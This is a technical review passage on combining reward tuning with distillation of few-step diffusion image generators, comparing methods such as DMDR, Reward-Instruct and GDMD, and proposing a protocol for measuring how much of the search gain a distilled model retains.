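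Search can only pick from the samples it draws, but a refiner can learn to produce outputs that would almost never appear in 256 draws. In a protein experiment by Shin and colleagues, where the reward favoured a varied mix of structural elements, the base model averaged −0.85, best-of-256 search −0.29 and the refiner 0.81. For an invertible flow model, every image has a corresponding noise, so a refiner could in principle produce any image. But the noise for an unusual image may be so atypical that the KL penalty rules it out.

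Because of the same freedom, the bound on divergence does not by itself prevent reward hacking. The bound limits how far the images move from the base distribution, whether or not they improve. If a flaw that raises the reward appears in one of every 100 base images, a refiner can put it in every image with a divergence of only $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats. The scale of the reward also matters, because multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\alpha$ by ten.

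Freezing the weights also does not guarantee natural images, since a refiner that moves far from typical Gaussian noise can produce inputs that yield strange images with high scores. A bad reward can also have unwanted effects on images that remain plausible. In the redness experiment, the refiner's images still looked like photographs, but they turned red although no test prompt specified that.

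## Adding a reward while distilling to a few steps

A noise refiner works with a few-step generator that has already been distilled. A developer who controls the distillation can instead train the student's weights to increase the reward. The developer can tune the multi-step teacher for reward and then distil it, distil the teacher first and then tune the student, or train for both at once.

With perfect training, it would make no difference whether the reward was added before, during or after distillation. Let $p$ be the teacher's distribution and $p^*$ the same distribution tilted by the reward. As the first section showed, a student approaches $p^*$ by raising its average reward while keeping its KL divergence from $p$ small. *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies this to distillation. DMD already provides an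 update that reduces the divergence, and reward training raises the average reward, so doing both at once aims at $p^*$. Tuning the teacher first turns $p$ into $p^*$, which the student then copies. Distilling first gives a student with distribution $p$, and tuning it with a KL penalty for moving away from its starting point also leads to $p^*$. In practice, the three orders give different results because each stage introduces errors, and the order determines which later stage those errors affect.

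### Reward-guided consistency distillation

An early joint method came from Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation*. A consistency student jumps straight to the final image, so every training update already produces a complete one. The method decodes that image, scores it and subtracts the score from the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{consistency}} - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[r(\hat x_0)]$$

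The reward's gradient therefore has to pass through only one evaluation of the student, not a long chain of steps.

Li, Feng and colleagues distilled Stable Diffusion 2.1 in 10,000 updates on eight A100 GPUs. Human raters generally preferred two-step images from the student trained with CLIPScore as the reward over the teacher's 50-step images. At four steps on the HPSv2 prompts, that student won 59.4% of comparisons with the teacher. A student trained with HPSv2.1 apparently won 57.1%, although the paper's text labels both figures as CLIPScore results.

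Using ImageReward as the reward covered the images with fine-grained noise. A proxy reward model that scores latents instead of decoded images fixed this. It combines CLIP's text encoder with a newly trained latent encoder. Each update uses three latents for the same prompt: a real image, the student's output, and the output of a slowly updated copy of the student. The proxy learns to rank each pair as the original reward model does. The student then maximises the proxy's score instead of the original model's. No gradient passes through the original reward model, so it doesn't have to be differentiable.

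The table gives results for four-step students, with HPSv2.1 averaged over four groups of prompts:

| Reward used in training | HPSv2.1 | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.05 |
| ImageReward, directly | 31.7 | 42.69 |
| ImageReward, through the proxy | 26.9 | 17.20 |
| HPSv2.1, directly | 34.0 | 25.11 |
| HPSv2.1, through the proxy | 28.2 | 17.52 |
| Teacher, 50 steps | 25.1 | 12.66 |

The proxy removed the noise and brought FID below that of the student trained without a reward. But the HPSv2.1 gain was also about 40% smaller, so some of the benefit may come from weaker optimisation. Comparing the proxy with a direct run at a smaller $\beta$ and equal HPSv2.1 would test this.

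Li, Feng and colleagues suspect that HPSv2.1 rated the noisy images highly because the reward model shrinks images before scoring them, which hides fine noise. But shrinking doesn't explain why the noise appears, because HPSv2.1, PickScore and CLIPScore also shrink images to 224 by 224 pixels, and none of them caused such noise even at an extreme $\beta$. HPSv2.1 instead led to repeated objects and saturated colours, PickScore to muted colours, and CLIPScore to images with the words of the prompt written in them.

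### DMDR's first stage: weighting the distillation update

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution Matching Distillation Meets Reinforcement Learning*, add the reward to DMD instead. Their method, DMDR, has two stages. Reward models give unreliable scores early in distillation because the student's images are still incoherent, so the first stage uses the reward only to weight the ordinary DMD update:

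$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r(x)/\beta}\,\big(s_{\text{fake}} - s_{\text{real}}\big)\frac{\partial G_\theta}{\partial\theta}\right]$$

An image with a higher reward gets a larger weight, and so a larger update. The program treats the weight as a constant, so it can score the student's finished four-step image without passing a gradient through the steps. It sets $\beta$ to the highest reward in the current batch to keep the weights from becoming too large.

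Two further measures help the student at the start, when its images are so unlike the teacher's that the teacher's score is unreliable. A LoRA pulls the teacher's distribution towards the student's and fades out as training proceeds. Training also uses high noise levels more often at first, because heavily noised versions of good and bad images look much alike.

On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the weighted update raised the reward faster than plain DMD, but the gain later levelled off. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the teacher's range of images limits what reweighting can achieve. The formula points to a more specific reason. The weight multiplies the difference between the two scores, which is zero when the student matches the teacher. The update therefore stops once the student matches the ordinary teacher, even though the paper describes its target as reward-tilted. Weighting can still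 change how quickly the student corrects different images, and which errors remain when the student cannot match the teacher exactly, as happens with guidance.

The choice of $\beta$ also makes the weighting weak. For positive rewards, every weight lies between 1 and $e$ (about 2.72). If the best image in a batch has an HPSv2.1 score of 0.32 and another scores 0.24, a large gap for this measure, the weights are 2.72 and 2.12, so the better image counts only 1.28 times as much. With a reward that can be negative, such as ImageReward, a batch in which every image scored below zero would make $\beta$ negative and give the worst images the largest weights.

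Changing the teacher's target avoids the first limitation. *FlashVSR+* (2026), a method for sharpening low-resolution video, generates several teacher continuations from each noisy student output and weights them by reward. The difference between their weighted and unweighted averages shifts the target for that output. A student that already matched the ordinary teacher would still receive an update towards higher reward. This requires extra sampling from the teacher during training.

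### DMDR's second stage: optimising the reward directly

Once the student produces reasonable images, DMDR switches to the sum of the distillation loss and a direct reward loss:

$$L = L_{\text{DMD}} + \lambda L_{\text{reward}}$$

By default, the reward loss uses ReFL, which passes the reward's gradient back through a single denoising step. In a multi-step model, ReFL trains only the last few steps. A few-step student learns to predict a clean image at every step, so ReFL can train even the first step. Policy-gradient and preference-pair methods also worked, but ReFL did best overall.

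In the main test of this idea, Jiang and colleagues distilled Stable Diffusion 3 Medium for 1,000 updates, then continued training one student with DMD only, one with the HPSv2.1 reward only, and one with both. The reward-only student reached the highest training reward, but its reward on test prompts levelled off and its DPG-Bench score collapsed. The student trained on both ended with a higher test reward and DPG-Bench score than the DMD-only student.

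This result shows the danger of dropping the distillation loss, but it provides little evidence about the order of training, because the successful student also began with distillation alone. It is also unclear whether a different penalty, such as one that keeps the student close to its starting point, would have prevented the collapse.

A second comparison, on the same model at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, does test the order:

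| Training | HPSv2.1 | DPG-Bench | Time to generate training images (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward tuning of the multi-step model | 31.06 | 86.43 | 9.24 to 10.57 |
| The same model after distillation | 30.42 | 85.92 | not reported |
| Joint training of a few-step student | 31.42 | 86.08 | 0.43 to 1.21 |

Distilling the tuned model lowered its HPSv2.1 score by 0.64 points, while the jointly trained student scored a full point higher than the distilled one. But HPSv2.1 was the training reward, and joint training continues to optimise it in the final student, whereas distillation does not. On DPG-Bench, which was not used in training, the joint student scored only 0.16 points higher than the distilled one and still below the tuned multi-step model. The comparison therefore supports joint training as a faster way to reach a high reward, but gives little evidence that the images are better.

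### How DMDR performs on other measures

In the full version, Jiang and colleagues trained each stage for 1,500 updates, with HPSv2.1 and a CLIP model as rewards. The four-step student of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium reached 32.11 on HPSv2.1, compared with 28.40 for the 50-step teacher. The student also scored slightly higher than the teacher on PickScore and the aesthetic score, which were not used as rewards.

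The overall GenEval score rose from 0.62 to 0.65. Scores improved from 0.74 to 0.84 for drawing two objects and from 0.67 to 0.81 for colours, but fell from 0.63 to 0.57 for counting and from 0.34 to 0.27 for position. The position score also fell on the other two models, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Preference rewards may depend little on correct positions, or four steps may be too few for the student to place objects as well as its teacher.

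The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between reward and distillation:

| $\lambda$ | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31.66 | 22.31 | 85.24 |
| 0.5 | 32.11 | 22.49 | 85.30 |
| 1 | 32.90 | 22.47 | 85.04 |
| 2 | 32.77 | 22.11 | 82.48 |

Raising the reward strength from 1 to 2 made every score worse, including the reward on these test prompts. Joint training makes a wider range of reward strengths usable, but the reward still has to be limited.

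Joint training also reduced variety, but at $\lambda = 0.5$ it did so only slightly more than distillation or reward tuning alone. The average LPIPS distance was 0.684 for the teacher, 0.566 for a student trained with DMD alone, 0.560 for the 50-step teacher tuned for reward without distillation, and 0.555 for DMDR at $\lambda = 0.5$. At $\lambda = 1$, the distance for DMDR fell further, to 0.527.

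Adding the reward did more harm in an ImageNet experiment by Jiang and colleagues, which used one-step students and a classifier as the reward. Recall, the share of real variety that the generated images cover, fell from 0.64 to 0.40, and FID rose from 2.13 to 6.95. Guidance at a scale of 1.5 had a similar effect, reducing recall to 0.48. Using both reduced it to 0.24.

Two other groups reproduced DMDR on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and found smaller gains. In the original experiments, it scored 4.1 points higher on HPSv2.1 than a student trained with DMD alone. In *GDMD*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured an advantage of only 0.4 points on their HPS scale, and their DMDR student scored below the teacher on PickScore and ImageReward. In *R_dm*, Fan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the policy-gradient version, which scored 29.50 on HPSv2.1, half a point above the teacher. Both groups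 used DMDR as a baseline for their own methods and may have tuned it less carefully, but the size of its advantage clearly depends on training details.

The sequential baselines in the original comparison may also be weak. Jiang and colleagues report that Hyper-SD, which was distilled first and tuned afterwards, scored 22.45 on HPSv2.1, 5.9 points below the teacher. Fan and colleagues found a gap of only 1.8 points when they ran Hyper-SD with a guidance scale of 5 on different prompts. A DMD student tuned afterwards on preference pairs is a fairer baseline. It scored 30.12 on HPSv2.1, two points below DMDR, at the same LPIPS distance.

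### Reward-Instruct: dropping the distillation loss

Luo, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rewards Are Enough for Fast Photo-Realistic Text-to-image Generation* that if the reward has most of the effect on the student in joint training, the distillation loss may be a compute-heavy way to keep the student from going wrong. They reimplemented Diff-Instruct++, an earlier method that adds a reward to a loss much like DMD's, and found that the reward's gradient was far larger than the distillation gradient throughout training.

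Their own method, first called R0 and later Reward-Instruct, starts from the weights of the multi-step model and runs it for only four steps. It trains the model to raise several rewards on the resulting images. There is no fake model to train and no need for real images. Other parts of the method keep the student in check:

- A penalty on the squared distance between the current and the original weights. Without it, training ended in bad images even with several rewards. Training a LoRA instead of all the weights limits the change further.
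- Random sampling noise. At each step, the sampler mixes the model's predicted noise with fresh noise in a random proportion, so the student has to work for many styles and layouts.
- Several rewards at once, which, as in CRAFT's filtering, makes it harder to exploit a flaw in any one of them.
- Normalised gradients. The program divides each reward's gradient by its own length, so that no single reward dominates. With a plain weighted sum, CLIPScore stayed low.

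Reward-Instruct also has a fifth ingredient, which makes the paper's title an overstatement. The program adds noise to the student's image, runs the frozen original model with and without the prompt, and moves the image in the direction of the difference. Luo and colleagues call this an implicit reward for prompt agreement, but it is the guidance term of the DMD update. Reward-Instruct therefore drops the matching term and keeps the guidance term. This fits the finding in *Decoupled DMD* that guidance can convert a model to few steps as long as something else keeps training stable. In Reward-Instruct, the weight penalty and the random noise keep it stable. Guidance failed without them, but with them it gave images of reasonable quality even before any learned reward was added.

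The students in this table take four steps:

| Model | Method | HPSv2.1 | CLIPScore | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | original, 25 steps | 30.19 | 34.28 | 29.11 |
| | reward-guided consistency distillation | 31.44 | 29.14 | 52.01 |
| | Diff-Instruct++ | 31.83 | 29.22 | 55.52 |
| | Reward-Instruct | 33.70 | 32.13 | 33.79 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | original, 28 steps | 31.37 | 34.13 | 28.72 |
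| | Reward-Instruct | 34.04 | 33.89 | 31.97 |

Reward-Instruct beat both earlier joint methods on every measure in the table, but its FID and CLIPScore were worse than those of the original models. Luo and colleagues report that the two earlier methods collapse when HPSv2.1 is the reward. This can't happen at every setting, because Li, Feng and colleagues trained with HPSv2.1 and obtained an FID of 25.11. The comparison also omits DMDR, so it doesn't show that a well-balanced distillation loss is unnecessary.

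The weight penalty adds little computation because it needs no extra network, but it controls the images only indirectly, since the size of a change in the weights can be a poor guide to how much the images change. A DMD loss measures departures from the teacher in the images themselves. Luo and colleagues openly give up matching the teacher's distribution. They treat generation as a search for images that all the rewards rate highly, and argue that with detailed prompts a lack of randomness is not necessarily a problem. Nothing in their objective would restore a kind of image that the student stopped making.

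### Two ways to merge the losses

A distillation loss and a reward loss can conflict when added together. Two 2026 methods try to avoid this by putting both losses in a common form.

GDMD, the method of Dong, Guo and colleagues, scores the distillation update instead of the student's image. A DMD update is equivalent to regression towards a target image, which is the current image plus the difference between the real and fake scores. The program decodes both the current image and the target and compares their rewards. It converts the difference into a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1, where ½ means that the target is no better than the current image. The student then learns from a loss that, at the usual setting, has its minimum at

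$$v = v_{\text{old}} + (2\rho - 1)(v_{\text{target}} - v_{\text{old}})$$

Here $v$ is the student's velocity prediction, $v_{\text{old}}$ comes from an earlier version of the student, and $v_{\text{target}}$ leads to the target image. If the target's reward is much higher, the student moves all the way to the target. If the rewards are equal, it does not move, and if the target's reward is lower, it moves in the opposite direction. The reward can strengthen, cancel or reverse a distillation update, whereas DMDR's first-stage weight can only make it larger or smaller. The program creates several targets to choose from by computing the scores at different noise levels and with different saved versions of the fake model.

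This reward loss is added to the ordinary DMD loss and makes up a small part of the total. It can be used from the start of training, because even when the student's images are poor, the program can check whether an update would improve them.

Dong, Guo and colleagues trained four-step students of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on CLIPScore and HPS, and used ImageReward as one of three held-out measures:

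| Method | HPS | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher with guidance, 50 steps | 28.10 | 1.08 |
| DMD | 28.91 | 0.97 |
| DMD plus reward on the images, same algorithm as GDMD | 28.94 | 1.16 |
| GDMD | 30.76 | 1.27 |

The third row is the most useful comparison because it uses the same reinforcement-learning algorithm and differs mainly in what the reward model scores. Scoring the targets improved both measures. In a user study, people preferred GDMD's image quality to the teacher's 55.1% of the time and to DMDR's 62.7% of the time.

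Fan and colleagues go the other way and turn distribution matching into a reward. A few-step sampler adds fresh noise after each step except the last, so each step has a known probability, and a policy-gradient method can make it more or less likely. They define a distribution-matching reward, $R_{\text{dm}}$, such that the policy gradient equals the DMD update exactly:

$$R_{\text{dm}}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t) = (s_{\text{real}} - s_{\text{fake}})\,\nabla_\theta G_\theta(x_t)$$

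Training drives this reward to zero, where the student matches the teacher, so it cannot grow without limit as an ordinary reward can.

The new definition lets standard reinforcement-learning tools be applied to distillation, though it changes nothing by itself. The program generates eight images per prompt and normalises each reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation. This steadies the distillation signal, which varies most at high noise levels. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the normalisation lowered FID from 24.94 to 23.07 in a short run without any other reward. With HPSv2.1 added as a reward, it lowered FID from 25.40 to 24.47 but also lowered HPSv2.1 slightly, from 30.39 to 30.22. The normalisation therefore improved fidelity to the data but not the added reward.

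The size of the distillation update varies during training, so a fixed reward weight is sometimes too strong and sometimes too weak. As a second change, Fan and colleagues scale the other rewards by the same varying factor, which also made DMDR more stable.

Their comparison includes teachers tuned for reward with Flow-GRPO, a policy-gradient method. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the joint four-step student had almost the same HPSv2.1 score as the tuned 50-step teacher (30.37 against 30.35). On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the student scored slightly lower than the tuned teacher (31.25 against 31.81) but had a better FID (24.44 against 29.27). Joint training can come close to the reward of a tuned multi-step model, though the comparison does not include students distilled from the tuned teachers.

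### The case for distilling first

Jacq, Couairon and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation*, argue against merging the stages. As the reward changes the student's images, they become less like the teacher's training images, so the teacher's predictions for them become less reliable and the distillation signal gets worse when it is most important.

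Their method first distils the teacher into an eight-step student without a reward and freezes a copy of it. In the second phase, each update generates an image with the current student, adds noise to it, denoises it in one step and scores the result. The reward's gradient passes through only that denoising step. The distillation loss remains, but it can now compare the student with frozen models from the first phase instead of the teacher. A second penalty keeps the student's predictions close to those of the frozen copy.

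On ImageNet, this gave a better trade-off between FID and reward than DRaFT and HyperNoise, for both two-step and eight-step students. It also beat Diff-Instruct++, although its student used eight steps and the Diff-Instruct++ student used one. The rewards were simple, such as smoothness or similarity to the word "red", so the results may not carry over to human preference. The method also worked on GenCast, a weather-forecasting model, with forecast accuracy as the reward. The distilled model was 7.5 times faster than the original and more accurate on 93% of the weather variables.

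Jiang and colleagues argue instead that a frozen distilled student is a poor reference, because distillation has already discarded some kinds of image. Suppose, for example, that the teacher's images follow a bell curve with variance 1, and the reward rises by one point per unit. At $\alpha = 1$, tilting the teacher moves its mean by 1. If the distilled student has a variance of only 0.5, tilting it moves its mean by only 0.5. The developer could halve $\alpha$ to reach the same mean, but the variance would remain at 0.5.

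Both methods distil first, although DMDR already weights distillation by the reward, and both keep a distillation loss while they optimise the reward directly. They disagree about what that loss should compare the student with, which may reflect how much each student lost in distillation. The eight-step student of Jacq and colleagues had an FID of 1.26, close to the teacher's 1.19, so its frozen copy had probably lost little. In DMDR's experiments, distilling Stable Diffusion 3 Medium to four steps reduced the LPIPS distance from 0.684 to 0.566, which makes the teacher the better reference.

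### Choosing an order

When the reward comes as a set of selected images, as in best-of-n fine-tuning, the natural choice is to tune the multi-step model first. Training a few-step student on such images with the ordinary denoising loss damages it, because the loss uses noisy versions of the given images instead of the latents the student produces when sampling. In *D-OPSD*, Jiang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Z-Image-Turbo, an eight-step model, with this loss, and its quality score fell from 3.51 to 2.42. Training a LoRA on the multi-step model and attaching it to the few-step one preserved quality but transferred little of the new subject or style. The tuned multi-step model therefore needs to be properly distilled afterwards, but developers can inspect it first and use it as the teacher for several students.

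Distilling first and tuning with a reward afterward suits developers who start from a released few-step model and don't have its teacher. *DualHeads* (2026) works in this setting, using only reward scores and reference samples. The student should be close to its teacher in quality and variety, and the tuning needs a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Without that penalty, there is a serious risk of the collapse in DPG-Bench scores that Jiang, Liu and colleagues observed.

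Joint training has the strongest results for four-step students, and it adds little overhead to DMD, which already keeps the teacher and the fake model in memory. It is less suited to distillation methods that tie the student closely to the teacher's sampling paths. In *ReDiF* (2025), adding a reward on the final image improved FID for progressive distillation and a version of DMD, but not for consistency distillation.

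A developer training a new four-step student can reasonably run DMD alone until the images are coherent, then add the reward at a low weight and raise it while a held-out prompt-agreement score holds steady. In the DMDR experiments, the DPG-Bench score barely changed between reward weights of $\lambda = 0.1$ and 1, then dropped by 2.6 points at 2, so a few short runs at widely spaced weights should be enough to find the limit.

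## Measuring how much of the search gain survives

Most of the methods so far beat their base model, but that alone doesn't tell us how much of the benefit of search they kept. Working this out takes three scores on the same measure: $B$ for the base model, $S$ for the base model with search, and $D$ for the distilled model with ordinary sampling. The retained share of the gain is

$$R = \frac{D-B}{S-B}$$

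The share of the search gain that survives is 0% when the distilled model is no better than the base model and 100% when it does as well as search. In the DMDR experiments, a reward-tuned model lost 0.64 HPSv2.1 points after distillation, a drop that is hard to judge without knowing how many points the tuning had added.

A second ratio, $R' = (D-B)/(S'-B)$, replaces $S$ with $S'$, the score when search runs on the distilled model. It falls below 100% when search can still improve that model's images. The table gives both ratios, calculated from scores in the earlier sections.

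| Method | Measure | Search on the base model | $R$ | $R'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperNoise, SD-Turbo | GenEval | ReNO | 57% | |
| | | best of 50 | 73% | |
| HyperNoise, SANA-Sprint | GenEval | ReNO | 45% | |
| | | best of 50 | 56% | |
| HyperNoise, FLUX-schnell | GenEval | ReNO | 50% | |
| LeNO, SDXL-Turbo | aesthetic score | best-of-n, 800 evaluations | 32% | 20% |
| | PickScore | best-of-n, 800 evaluations | 75% | 63% |
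| | ImageReward | best-of-n, 800 evaluations | 59% | 38% |
| DAV | aesthetic score | DAS | 145% | 70% |
| DAV-KL | aesthetic score | DAS | 87% | 49% |
| VIDD | β-sheet share | best of 32 | 371% | |
| | docking score | best of 32 | 73% | 45% |

Distillation gives up more of the search gain than caching does, but saves far more computation. On SD-Turbo, HyperNoise keeps 57% of ReNO's gain in 1.5% of the time per image. *CachedSearch* (Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation search needs in video models by reusing stored results while exploring candidates. With eight candidates, it kept 94.7% of best-of-n's gain with 63% of the computation.

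### Why the share can exceed 100%

The simplest reason is that several rounds of search and training can raise the reward more than one search. In the ideal case calculated earlier, with normally distributed rewards and perfect copying, a model trained for three rounds of best-of-4 gets 227% of the gain from one best-of-4 search. DAV's 145% comes from 100 smaller rounds. That figure also compares DAV with DAS, a different search from the one DAV trains on, so it isn't strictly a share of the teacher's gain.

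Training can also use success on one prompt to improve results on others, whereas search starts over for every image. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, studied Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after tuning with Flow-GRPO, which used GenEval's object detector as the reward. The tuned model can still be compared with search, although it did not learn from search results. On prompts that ask for a spatial relation, such as a cup left of an umbrella, the base model succeeded in 16% of its images and the tuned model in 94%. With 128 tries per prompt and a perfect choice among them, the base model succeeded on only 89% of prompts.

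Zhang and Liu suggest that many of these prompts fail because the base model attends only weakly to the relation, so correcting this on some prompts would help on all of them. They did not measure whether training updates for different prompts point in the same direction, but the results are consistent with this explanation. On 31 relation prompts, the base model never succeeded in 32 tries, and the tuned model succeeded 93% of the time.

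### Why one ratio can mislead

The share of the search gain that survives depends on how good the search was. Bucciarelli and colleagues measured GenEval for one-step SANA-Sprint, using a standard multimodal verifier to pick the best image. The score was 71.6 for one image, 75.4 for the best of two, 78.8 for the best of four and 80.4 for the best of six. HyperNoise's five-point gain on the same generator would be 132% of the gain from best of two, 69% of the gain from best of four and 57% of the gain from best of six. These percentages are approximate because the two projects measured slightly different base scores.

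The verifier matters as much as the search budget. In *Keystone*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) turn each prompt into questions about objects, counts, colours and positions, and have a multimodal model answer them. They compared searches on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which scores 0.68 on GenEval with one sample. The last column shows the share of the search gain that a hypothetical student scoring 0.75 would retain.

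| Search (144 to 160 evaluations) | GenEval | $R$ for a student at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| SMC with ImageReward | 0.71 | 233% |
| Best of 4 with VQAScore | 0.76 | 88% |
| Best of 4 with Keystone's questions | 0.79 | 64% |
| Early pruning with Keystone's questions | 0.82 | 50% |

A high share can therefore mean that the search was weak. On four of VIDD's five tasks, for example, the share ranged from 300% to about 700% because best-of-n gained so little.

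Another measure is the exchange rate, the smallest number of base samples that search needs to match one sample from the trained model. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) introduced it for the same base model and Flow-GRPO checkpoint, using 398 new prompts. With a perfect picker, it took 7.5 base images to match one tuned image. With a vision-language model as the picker, even 32 base images were not enough. The exchange rate avoids an arbitrary budget but still depends on the picker.

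The exchange rate also depends on the prompts. Zhang and Liu found an average rate of 31 on GenEval, but the rate was between 4 and 10 for five of the six skills and above 128 for spatial relations. The retained share also varies by skill. In *Noise Hypernetworks*, HyperNoise on SD-Turbo kept 36% of ReNO's gain at giving each object the right colour, 42% at drawing two objects and 55% at counting, but 175% at positioning objects, where ReNO gained only four points.

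Changing the measure can reverse a ranking. DAV kept more of DAS's gain than DAV-KL did on the aesthetic score, but on ImageReward, which DAV did not optimise, DAV kept 29% and DAV-KL kept 135%. However, DAS had gained only 0.17 points on ImageReward, and Lee and colleagues reported a standard deviation of 0.21 in DAV's score across three training seeds. A change of one standard deviation would move DAV's share by more than 120 percentage points.

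Even a held-out judge can be biased towards one side. Bhatnagar compared one image per prompt from the tuned model with the best of 16 images from the base model, as chosen by the vision-language picker. The tuned model was ahead by 10.8 points with an object-detector judge and by 5.5 points with human labellers, but search was ahead by 0.5 points with a vision-language judge. The retained share of the search gain would be above 100% with the detector and slightly below 100% with the vision-language judge.

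The labels show where these judges go wrong. The detector, which resembles the training reward, accepted 89.7% of the correct tuned images but only 78.9% of the correct images chosen by search. The vision-language judge, which resembles the picker and tends to miss the same mistakes, accepted 34.7% of the wrong images chosen by search, compared with 18.8% of the wrong tuned images.

The ratio is also sensitive to small errors when the scores are close together. *Noise Hypernetworks* gives HyperNoise's score on FLUX-schnell as 0.72 in its table and 0.71 in its text, which changes the share from 50% to 37.5%. Even if 0.72 is right, all three scores are rounded to two decimals, so the share could be anywhere from 37.5% to 62.5%.

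Sampling error is often larger. The share equals $R = 1 + (D-S)/(S-B)$. In Bhatnagar's main test, the 95% interval for $D-S$, the difference between the tuned model and search, was about 3.6 points either way. If search had gained 11 points, as ReNO did on SANA-Sprint, that uncertainty alone would make the share uncertain by about 32 percentage points either way. Narrowing this to 10 points either way would take around 4,000 prompts instead of 398.

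### Where the gain is lost

Losses during search, before the student is trained, lower both $S$ and $D$, so the retained share doesn't measure them. In Bhatnagar's test, at least one of 16 base images was correct for 75.6% of prompts, but the picker chose a correct one for only 58.8%. A single base image was correct for 41.2%, so the picker missed almost half of the available gain. A student that copied the picker's choices perfectly would have the same loss and still have a retained share of 100%.

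Errors in estimating future reward from blurry early previews also weaken the teacher. Lee and colleagues suggest that models distilled to fewer steps could give better estimates. Fan and colleagues' Keystone experiments indicate that the reward model is often the larger problem. They tested how often each judge ranked a correct image above an incorrect one. On counting prompts, ImageReward did so 72% of the time for finished images but only 52% for previews at step 8 of 40, barely better than chance. Keystone's questions did so 93% of the time for finished images and 86% for previews. The previews therefore contained most of the information needed to rank the images, and a better judge could improve the training data without any change to the student.

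The student can also lose some of the search gain because its capacity is limited. HyperNoise, for example, kept none of ReNO's gain on SANA-Sprint when its LoRA had rank 8 instead of 64. A larger adapter can fix this, but it cannot remove the limit set by a refiner's frozen generator. If the student falls short of search even on its training prompts, capacity or the training procedure is the likely cause.

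A student that does well on training prompts but worse on new ones probably needs more data, or more varied data. Zhang and Liu trained adapters on spatial relations using 60 object classes and held out 20 others. After 26,000 images, one sample from the adapter was equivalent to only two or three base samples. After 78,000, its success rate had risen from 17% to 53% for pairs of familiar objects (equivalent to nine base samples), but only to 40% for pairs of unfamiliar ones (five base samples). Another 17,000 images brought almost no improvement. Zhang and Liu used reinforcement learning, with one training seed per run, but students of search also have to generalise from a finite set of images.

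The search gain is hardest to preserve when the search result depends on the individual image. ReNO adjusts each starting noise using the score of the image it produces, while HyperNoise predicts the adjustment without that score. ReNO's optimized noise is in principle a fixed function of the starting noise and the prompt, so a large enough network could learn it, but that function may be too irregular to learn from a practical amount of data.

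Samplers that add noise at every step impose a stricter limit. Search can compare several noisy candidates before choosing one, whereas the student must make its prediction before the noise is drawn. If the reward always favours moving in one direction, the student can learn to shift its prediction that way. But suppose moving a latent left or right gives a good image and leaving it in the middle gives a bad one. Search picks each side half the time, so its average choice is the middle. A student that samples its step from a bell curve of fixed width learns that average and gains nothing from the step, though it may still learn the choice at another step.

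The share of the search gain that survives is best measured on averages, not on matched images. Bhatnagar compared the base and tuned models on the same starting noises. Tuning corrected 51.7% of the failed images and spoiled 7.7% of the successful ones. The tuned model was better overall, but it was no more likely to correct near misses, which a search might have targeted, than other failed images.

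### Searching again after distillation

$R'$ can be below 100% even when the student learns perfectly. In the ideal case, a student that copies best-of-4 perfectly gains 1.03 standard deviations of reward, so $R$ is 100%. Running best-of-4 on that student raises the gain to 1.77, so $R'$ is only 58%. After four perfect rounds, $R'$ would be 87%. DAV's 70% therefore mainly shows that search is still useful, and can't be read as a loss of 30%.

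In Bhatnagar's test, best-of-16 with the vision-language picker raised the base model from 41.2% to 58.8% and the tuned model from 68.0% to 77.8%. For the tuned model, $R$ is 152% and $R'$ is 73%. Search still added 9.8 points to the tuned model, compared with 17.6 for the base model, so a developer could combine tuning and search for difficult or important images.

If search adds little after distillation, the model may already be near the best achievable score, or its images may be too similar for selection to help. The success rate with a perfect picker, which is the chance that at least one image in a batch succeeds, helps to tell these apart. If it falls well below the base model's, the training has removed useful images. Zhang and Liu found that, for single objects, pairs of objects, counting and colours, tuning greatly improved the first image but barely changed the chance of at least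 one success in 32. The base model could already solve almost all of these prompts, so there was little room for improvement. Bhatnagar also cites work by Wang and Ying in which tuned models' advantage over the base model shrank or reversed at large sample counts.

### A measuring protocol

The following procedure gives the retained share, the exchange rate and the value of further search from one set of images:

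1. Choose the settings on development prompts, then fix the main measure and search budget before generating any test images. Both Bhatnagar and Fan and colleagues tuned on separate prompts.
2. Use test prompts that the student never saw, including some with unfamiliar objects and wording. Report each type of prompt separately.
3. Generate 32 images per prompt with the base model and 32 with the distilled model, from the same starting noises.
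4. Score every image with the picker and with at least two held-out judges of different kinds. None of the judges should be the picker or the training reward.
5. Calculate best-of-n for both models at several budgets, such as 2, 4, 8 and 16.
6. Have people check a sample of the selected images without knowing which model made them.

Step 5 needs no further images. For each prompt, sort the $m$ images from the lowest picker score to the highest, and let $e_i$ be the held-out score of the $i$th. That image wins a random group of $n$ if the other $n-1$ all come from the $i-1$ images below it. The average result of best-of-n is therefore

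$$A(n) = \sum_{i=n}^{m}\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{m}{n}}\,e_i$$

Averaging over all possible groups removes the randomness of choosing a single group, although the estimate becomes less reliable as $n$ approaches $m$. SMC and noise optimisation still need a separate run for each budget. If the student learned from one of these searches, the comparison should also include that search at the budget used in training.

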